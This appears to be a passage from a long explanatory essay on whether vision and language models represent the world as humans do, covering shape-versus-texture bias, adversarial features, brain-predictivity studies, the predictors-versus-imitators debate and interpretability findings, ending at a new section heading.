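An image classifier's target function consists of the labels that people give to photographs, so unlike a board position or a street map, it depends on human judgment. The network has to match people's labels for which pictures show a cat, but any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss, including the outline of the ears, the texture of the fur, the sofa in the background, or a pattern in the pixels too faint for anyone to notice.

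People rely heavily on shape. In 1988, the psychologist Barbara Landau and colleagues reported that when young children learn a name for a new object, they apply it to other objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same size or texture. Adults easily recognise line drawings, which have almost no texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

For several years, most researchers assumed that image classifiers worked much like human vision. The standard classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image and combine the results over larger and larger areas. They seemed to detect edges first, then parts such as wheels, then whole objects.

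Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture come from different objects. One has the outline of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next most likely labels were a lemur and a black swan.

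People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right answer. The table includes only responses that matched the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

One explanation is that texture is enough to classify most of the photographs in ImageNet, the collection on which all four networks were trained. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the shape of most objects. Its five highest-ranked labels still included the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

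To test this explanation, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% on the repainted images, even after training on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and the proportion of its choices that matched shape in the original experiment rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, though none of them had been included in its training. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

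### Larger models and new tests

Later models chose the shape much more often. In 2023, researchers at Google reported a share of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Imagen, a model trained to generate pictures from descriptions, reached 99% when other researchers used it as a classifier. In a 2025 study of models that combine vision and language, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues moved the share between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt.

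These scores are meaningful only if the test separates shape from texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that three problems prevent it from doing so cleanly. First, the "texture" often includes colours and small shapes. The texture for "bottle", for example, is a picture of many bottles. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second problem with evidence that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did, although the networks had not changed.

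Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the form of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and converting images to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the same images. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

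| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. These edges may explain part of the drop.

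However, the same table shows that networks depend on texture more than people do. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that texture is the main cue for networks, but not against the claim that they rely on it more than people do. The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues' definition can include a repeated small shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues treat part-level contours as local shape.

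Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape score because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. They also showed the original images to people, who often couldn't recognise the textures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. In the original experiment, people may therefore have chosen the shape 95.9% of the time partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

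Some of the gap between people and networks comes from training. Modern training methods more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, was close to people in every column. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image, it relied more on texture for satellite photographs, where fields and housing have different surface patterns, and more on colour for medical images.

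### Patterns too faint to see

Besides textures, which people can see, classifiers use patterns that people don't notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. To make one, a computer applies gradient descent to the image instead of the weights. It calculates how each pixel affects the probability of the wrong class, then changes every pixel a tiny amount in the direction that raises that probability. The network can then classify a photograph of a dog as a frog, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person.

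One explanation was that adversarial examples exploit meaningless quirks of a particular network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the alterations contain real information about the class. They defined a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

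the average of y·f(x) is above zero,

which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

An idealised example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. Each small colour photograph in CIFAR10 contains 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that every cat photograph has a fixed pattern that raises half of these numbers by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, and that every dog photograph has the reverse. Ordinary variation between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each number, hides the pattern at any one pixel. But a network can combine all 3,072 numbers by adding those that the cat pattern raises and subtracting those that it lowers. The pattern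 then contributes about +31 to the total for a cat and −31 for a dog. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of about 11, so the sign of the total is right 99.7% of the time. Changing each number by 0.02 is enough to turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like this:

1. They trained a classifier on ordinary photographs.
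2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class at random and altered the pixels until the classifier favoured that class. In CIFAR10, the typical change to each number was less than 1% of the brightness range.
3. They replaced the photograph's label with the new class. To a person, the result is a set of ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
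5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

They also ran a stricter version, in which the new class depended on the old one, so that all dogs might become "frogs". They used CIFAR10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
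| Altered, new class picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

By comparison, the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels were right on only about 10% of new photographs, no better than guessing. In the first version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the visible content is equally uninformative about the label. The only important difference is the faint alteration, which raised accuracy to 63.3%, so it must contain something that also occurs in real photographs of the class. If the alteration were only a quirk of the first network, the second network could have learned it perfectly without becoming more accurate on unaltered photographs.

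The stricter version rules out the explanation that altering a dog towards "frog" adds a little visible frog to the picture, and that the new network learns from that. In a comment published later in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could explain part of the result for random classes. In the stricter version, a network that relied on visible content would learn that things shaped like dogs are "frogs" and get every ordinary dog wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network had to depend more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones.

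Other critics accepted the result but interpreted it more narrowly. Eric Wallace argued that the second network was indirectly copying the first. He showed that a network can learn a surprising amount from another network's mistakes alone, without adversarial alterations. Even if he is right about how the information reached the second network, the first network must still have learned it from real photographs. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial alterations that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples are quirks, and the 2019 experiment shows only that not all of them are.

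*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Ang Li and colleagues, questions how general these non-robust features are. In networks trained with other objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, they were much less useful than robust features. They may therefore be shortcuts that suit classification by label, rather than a general description of the image that people miss.

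The alterations also affect people slightly. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that when people had to choose which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat, they picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The effect appeared only when the experimenters forced a choice. It suggests that human vision is somewhat sensitive to these patterns but gives them very little weight.

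### Predicting neurons from networks, and networks from neurons

If networks use patterns that people ignore, their internal activity should contain information that the brain's activity lacks. Neuroscientists usually test the reverse, whether a network's activity contains the information in the brain's. They show the same images to a monkey and a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's responses. How well this sum predicts the neuron's responses to new images is called forward predictivity. Many of these tests use the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Networks do well on these tests even though they learned from labels and not from brain recordings. The next section covers similar comparisons between language models and the human brain.

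Forward predictivity, which measures how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons, cannot detect features that the network encodes but the neurons do not. Suppose that each neuron responds to some mixture of an object's size and shape, and that a network encodes size, shape and a faint pattern in the pixels. Each neuron's response can be reproduced perfectly by a weighted sum of the network's units, even though no weighted sum of the neurons can reproduce a unit that responds to the pixel pattern.

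Muzellec and Kar therefore ran the test in both directions in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026). According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object (five kinds of animal, plus faces, apples, cars, chairs and planes) against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same things as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract on the project, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

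The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses. The neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly, even in networks that predicted the neurons well. When Muzellec and Kar used each monkey's neurons to predict the other's, the predictions worked about equally well in both directions, so comparing two visual systems does not always produce such a gap.

One monkey's recording sites can predict the other's, so even a few hundred sites, a tiny sample of the neurons in IT, contain much of what a typical IT site encodes. This makes it less likely that the sample fails to predict some of a network's thousands of units only because nobody recorded the matching neurons. Those units are unusual by the standards of IT, but they might still correspond to neurons elsewhere in the brain, or to combinations of neurons that a weighted sum can't capture.

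Muzellec and Kar call the units that the neurons predict well "common" and the units that they predict badly "unique". The common units better predicted how people and monkeys behave when recognising objects. This correlation doesn't show how much the network's own answers depend on its unique units, but removing those units would test that. If they contain non-robust features, removing them should make the network less accurate on ordinary photographs and harder to fool. The size of the gap varied with the number of dimensions in the network's activity and with how the network was trained, including whether it was trained to resist adversarial alterations.

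### Closing the gap from one side

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to narrow the gap by changing how a network is trained. Their network, a ResNet-50, learns without labels by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They compared it with the brain using recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex and 3,200 images.

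They changed how the network's activity was spread over different directions. If one sorts the directions from the most variable to the least, the variance along the i-th direction falls off roughly as

i^(−α).

A larger α means that the activity is concentrated in fewer directions. The researchers added a penalty to the loss that pushed α towards a chosen value. They did not use any brain recordings in training.

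In the networks with the largest α, the share of the units' variance that the neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. To combine both directions in one score, the researchers used Muzellec and Kar's formula

2FR / (F + R),

where F is forward predictivity and R is reverse predictivity. The score stays low if either of them is low. It rose from about 20% to 31%.

Forward predictivity fell sharply, however, although Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest. A combined score of 20% with R at 12% implies that F was about 60%, and a score of 31% with R at 29% implies that it fell to about 33%. Rounding makes these estimates rough, especially the first, but the drop is large regardless. The network became easier to predict from the brain partly because its activity had become simpler, and it lost some of what had made it a good predictor of the brain. The experiment also covers only one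 layer of one type of network. It shows that training can change the asymmetry, but not yet that training can make a network represent images as a monkey does.

Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks to predict how memorable an image is as well as what it shows (*Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals*). These networks had fewer units unlike anything in the recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

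### What networks and brains share

Vision models have shared dimensions as well as unique units. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that some dimensions recur across very different architectures, objectives and training sets. Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted responses in macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. A likely reason is that the models and the brain have both adapted to the same visual world.

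In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) compared three networks with brain scans of five people to find which distinctions networks and brains treat alike. Kamitani took a change between two images, such as from a lifeless object to an animal, and tested whether the resulting change in brain activity translates into the resulting change in the network. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means a match no better than chance. The living–lifeless distinction scored 0.39, the best of the six main distinctions, and the next best scored 0.52. Simple visual properties such as brightness matched best between early visual areas and early network layers, and differences in meaning matched best between later areas and deeper layers.

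The resemblance also depends on when researchers measure the brain and what the animal is doing. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream’s execution* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019), convolutional networks that pass information only forwards explained less than 20% of the variance in IT between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. During that period, the objects in many of the harder images became identifiable from the activity of the monkeys' neurons. The brain's visual pathway has many feedback connections, and networks with such connections predicted the late responses better, as did deeper networks without them. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks also match IT less well when monkeys have to identify objects than when they just look at them.

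For a while, more accurate networks were also better models of the brain, as neuroscientists had hoped. But in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that on three benchmarks the match with primate vision has levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as networks have reached or passed human accuracy. This would be expected if further gains in accuracy come partly from patterns that primates don't use.

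### Training on human judgements of similarity

Ordinary class labels contain very little information about how people see the relations between things. If a network assigns 90% probability to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, the cross-entropy loss is the same whether the other 10% goes to "wolf" or to "lorry", though most people would consider "wolf" a far more sensible mistake. Class labels therefore don't directly train a network to represent dogs as closer to wolves than to lorries, although networks often learn to do so because dogs and wolves look alike.

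Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues added this information to the target in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from a large existing collection of judgements in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Given a dog, a wolf and a lorry, most people would pick the lorry, which implies that they consider the dog and the wolf the most similar pair. A network can do the same task by comparing its representations of the three pictures.

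The human judgements covered too few pictures to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers used them to adjust the representations of one existing model with a fairly simple transformation. This adjusted model, the teacher, then predicted how people would judge millions of new sets of three pictures and how confident they would be. The researchers trained other vision models to reproduce these predictions.

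The retrained models agreed with people more often, including on a new set of judgements that the researchers collected. The new judgements ranged from broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, to fine ones within a single category. The models also became uncertain in more of the cases where people were slow to answer. Retraining also reorganised their representations so that broad categories such as animals and food formed clearer groups, and the models did better on several tests of learning from few examples or recognising unusual images.

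Part of the difference between networks and people comes from the training target, and changing the target reduces that difference. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work by Muttenthaler and others, which found that the training signal affects this kind of alignment more than model size does. But the new target covers only similarity judgements, so a network can place dogs near wolves, as people do, and still recognise both from patterns that people can't see. The experiment changed the network's representations, but it provides much less evidence about whether the steps that produce them became more human.

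### Easy pictures and current models

The classifiers in most of these experiments are small and old by current standards. Today's leading models handle both text and images, and they make far fewer mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some questions are text only, and others include pictures. One shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

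The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required a model to be right on repeated attempts and on every variant, these five averaged 85.8%. The best of them scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve at least one variant in every family within four attempts, so their failures were mostly lapses rather than a complete inability to do the task.

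Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, plausibly because it can't recover a detail missing from the model's representation of the picture.

These figures overstate how often current models fail at everyday tasks. The researchers built every family from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once, and they kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. The results still show that a model can be excellent on average and fail questions that almost nobody would get wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the questions over the previous six months.

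Results depend heavily on the choice of questions. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people had shown they could solve. The best of the eight models tested found the right answer within three attempts for only 65.6% of them. According to the paper's conclusion, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed part of the picture or saw it correctly and then reasoned badly.

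People and networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Confusions can be lopsided, as when someone often mistakes a wolf for a dog but rarely a dog for a wolf. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) measured this lopsidedness in people and in several families of image classifiers. Some families were about as accurate as people but had significantly more lopsided confusions. Others differed from people in accuracy but not in lopsidedness.

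## Predicting human text and thinking like a human

A language model learns from whole passages that people wrote, including their arguments, explanations and mistakes, so one might expect it to pick up much more of how they think than an image classifier does from labels. Some people go further and conclude that a model trained on human text can only imitate people and never become more capable than they are.

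### An actress who plays someone else's mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against that conclusion in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The argument runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts a language model to predict text, which is a different task from writing it.
2. Predicting a text is often harder than writing it, and can be far beyond the writer's own abilities.
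3. It would therefore be surprising if a model solved this task by thinking as the writers do.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can pick two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the text from left to right has to factorise 8,633 before it can give 89 a high probability. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still quick, but there is no known practical way to factorise the product on an ordinary computer.

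A hash function scrambles a text into a short code, and its designers try to make it easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of these codes, each followed by its original text. To predict the texts from the codes, a model would have to reverse the function.

Ordinary writing contains milder cases. A journalist reports the result of an election after hearing it, but a model has to predict the result from the preceding words. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse, while the model predicts each token in one pass through its layers.

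To predict human text, a model must also predict human mistakes. Suppose someone writes "seperate" instead of "separate" 30% of the time. The model's loss on this word is lowest if it gives the misspelling a probability of 30%, just as the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is a 70% probability of heads. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who makes the errors she expects her character to make, and who may get them all right without being error-prone herself.

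The argument works well against the supposed ceiling, because the loss keeps falling as predictions improve, even once they are better than any person's. It gives less support to the claim about how models think, since human methods might still be the easiest way to do a harder task.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an essay from May 2023, argues more generally that a system can predict a process well without working like that process, however hard the prediction is. For example, a programmer can often tell what a short Python program will print by reading it, without going through the instructions the processor would execute. The essay also considers a hypothetical model trained on an alien civilisation's internet, which might think like the aliens but might instead have more in common with a model trained on human text.

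On this view, human-looking mistakes are weak evidence of human-like thinking, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. A model and a distracted person may simply be about equally good at a task. The essay covers only predictions of the next token or the next few, not reasoning that a model writes down. One commenter on the essay defended a narrower comparison between models and people making snap judgements, and suggested training a person and a network on the same unfamiliar sequence to see whether they make the same errors.

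### What a limited system learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report. Doing that perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting the internet perfectly. A physicist looking at data from a particle collider, for example, would have to predict the collisions. Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human compares perfect performance of one task with ordinary performance of the other.

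Kulveit also pointed out that we can infer little about what a limited system will learn from the minimum of its loss. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, illustrated this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A network trained on this game would probably win only a third of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about the network from the difficulty of perfect play.

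Limited resources can make a model either more or less like a person. If a pupil always forgets to carry, and so writes 27 + 64 = 81, the model needs the fewest resources to predict the pupil's answers if it also adds without carrying. Kulveit expects this to be common for systematic errors, while random errors may not be worth the resources needed to predict them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being a human is not enough to do the model's task. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this, but noted that the conclusion about thinking depends on whether the model's task differs from being a human, and very little on which is harder. That seems right. The reviewer added in 2024 that the question was becoming less relevant because companies no longer train models only to predict human text.

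Christiano agreed that models probably think in ways very unlike people, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. We can't answer this from the loss. In the first case, the model works out the answer by its own means and then predicts that a knowledgeable person would write it. In the second, it predicts the steps a person would write down, and reaches the answer because those steps work.

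Christiano suggested a test in which a model forecasts how a news story will turn out, first directly and then by predicting the words of a person who thinks through the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from following human steps. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, because a model also has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

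In arithmetic, Claude's two-path addition is an example of the first case, and Olmo's written working is an example of the second. Newer reasoning models complicate the test because developers also train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a good final answer. The steps these models write may therefore no longer resemble what a person would write.

### A training task is not a way of thinking

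*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), distinguishes what a system was trained to do from how it works inside. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about either. According to an influential theory called predictive coding, the brain also adjusts its connections to predict its next sensations, but a person doing sums doesn't experience the arithmetic as prediction. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped Claude's method for ending lines of text, but the method consists of comparing positions on curves.

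Alexander argues against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors. The distinction between a training task and the mechanism it produces also weakens the last step of Yudkowsky's argument. If we can infer so little about a mechanism from its training task, then a difference between two tasks is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Alexander thinks brains and models look roughly alike at the level of ordinary ideas, such as remembering that tigers pounce, and about equally strange at the level of neurons. The part about human thought is mostly a guess.

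### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The attribution graphs that revealed Claude's addition circuit also contain steps that look much more human. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, and much of the computation was the same in all three. Features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness, and separate features for the prompt's language determined whether the output was "large", "grand" or "大".

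The researchers could replace each of these parts separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, Claude gave a word for "little" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave a word for "cold". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

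A shared representation of French and English matters for the debate because a model could have learned to predict the two languages with entirely separate mechanisms. Many psychologists think bilingual people also connect the words of both languages to shared meanings. But a shared representation saves a network from learning each fact twice, so it could develop for reasons unrelated to imitating people.

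Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about, and chose disturbed vision. In the graph, features for the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision. Features for a gallbladder or bile duct disorder were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

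A doctor might well describe the same steps of forming a hypothesis and then looking for a symptom that would confirm it. Claude's addition circuit is much less human-like, perhaps because medical texts, unlike worked sums, state each link that the model uses. The method may also exaggerate the model's resemblance to a doctor, because the researchers interpret features by naming them after human concepts.

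### Predicting brain scans

The largest body of evidence for similarity comes from neuroscience. A commenter on *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* listed more than a dozen studies in which language models' internal activity predicted human brain activity. The essay's author replied that such studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thinking as a whole.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether these results might be statistical artefacts. Six adults had read 243 simple sentences while functional MRI measured blood flow in their brains. As in the studies of monkeys' vision, Parra used a weighted sum of a model's activity to predict the brain's responses, testing the predictions on sentences not used to fit the weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity,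 divided by 0.32, the estimated maximum given the noise in the scans. The best of 19 language models scored 0.65, which implies a raw correlation of about 0.21.

Compressing the scans from about 200,000 numbers to 50 made little difference to the intact models' scores, so the match doesn't come merely from having so many numbers to fit. The match disappeared for three transformers trained on proteins instead of text, which rules out the architecture alone as an explanation. But this comparison doesn't show which aspect of language matters, because a protein model has no information about what English words mean.

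Parra also removed the signals that encode word order, and scores fell by up to 0.4. This suggests the match depends on more than individual words. However, the models had never learned to work without those signals, so removing them may have disrupted their activity more generally.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports similar matches in people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. It also tested whether the match arises because brains and models both predict words. If so, the layers that best predict brain activity might be expected to follow the pattern of the model's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. They followed neither that pattern nor a measure of how compressed each layer's activity is. The paper concludes that brain scores are robust but are weaker evidence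 of shared computation than many researchers have assumed. The scores may mainly reflect the meanings of words, which brains and models both have to represent.

Such scores also ignore anything extra in the model, the blind spot that reverse predictivity exposed in vision.

### Heads that resemble the brain and heads that solve the task

If brain scores reflect shared computation, the parts of a model that most resemble the brain should be important for the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, using 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

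The task is to complete a pattern. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, in this case B. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG) while a camera tracked their eyes. The models received the same patterns in words or symbols, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk".

The eight patterns make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers used recordings from electrodes at the front of the head to calculate how differently people's brains responded to the two patterns. They made the same 28 comparisons for every attention head in a model. An attention head's brain score is high if the pairs that differ most in its responses also differ most in the brain's.

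They gave each head two other scores. The patching score measured how much the probability of the right answer rose when they copied the head's output from a normal prompt into one with a scrambled pattern. The concept score measured how consistently the head represented each pattern across English words, German words and symbols.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017. Their correlation with concept scores averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33, depending on the model. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score, highest first, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

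| Heads removed first | Largest drop in accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The first row is unsurprising, because the patching score selects heads for their effect on this same task. The last row is more informative. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing the most brain-like heads hurt performance more than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-like heads do contribute, though much less than the most important heads.

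Of the 20 most brain-like heads in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, nine attended mainly to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and seven to repeated symbols. Across all 17 models, the attention of heads of the first kind had an average correlation of 0.37 with where people looked. Yet removing these heads was usually less harmful than removing random ones. In Llama, removing 800 of them lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%.

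A head can therefore closely resemble human attention and contribute little to the answer, although other heads may have compensated for some of those removed. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people look at it because it is unusual or because they have solved the puzzle. The brain measurements are averaged over people and may reflect how they inspected the icons as much as how they reasoned.

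Two other studies found closer links between a model's resemblance to the brain and its performance. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva trained versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to match brain activity less well while keeping their ability to predict text. Pinier and colleagues report that this harmed the models' performance on later tasks. They also cite a 2025 study in which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out units in language models with a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. Those units resembled the brain more than random units did, and the models depended on them. Both results concern language in general. Brains and models may represent language in similar ways even if they solve a particular puzzle differently.

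### Robins, penguins and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares representations in more detail, using the categories that people sort things into. It uses 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

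The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group these words by their embeddings in more than 40 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item's embedding was to its category's, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that predict the next token. A low correlation means that typicality isn't stored as closeness between embeddings. A model might still be able to identify the more typical bird, because later layers could compute typicality.

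Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a way of grouping items by

L = complexity + β × spread.

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is, so it rises as groups become smaller and more numerous. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The weight β was 1, and a lower L counts as more efficient.

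Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6, perhaps because penguins and seals appear in similar texts.

| Groups | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |

The second grouping puts the birds together, as people do, but has a much higher L. In the study, the models' groups had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend towards statistical compression, while human concepts keep details that help with flexible reasoning.

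Part of this difference is probably built into the comparison. The k-means algorithm looks for the groups with the smallest spread in a model's embedding space. People did not choose their categories to minimize that spread, so human categories would likely score worse in that space whatever people's concepts are like. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a difference between models and people. The researchers also found no clear relation between L and models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

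### The same mistakes in everyday reasoning

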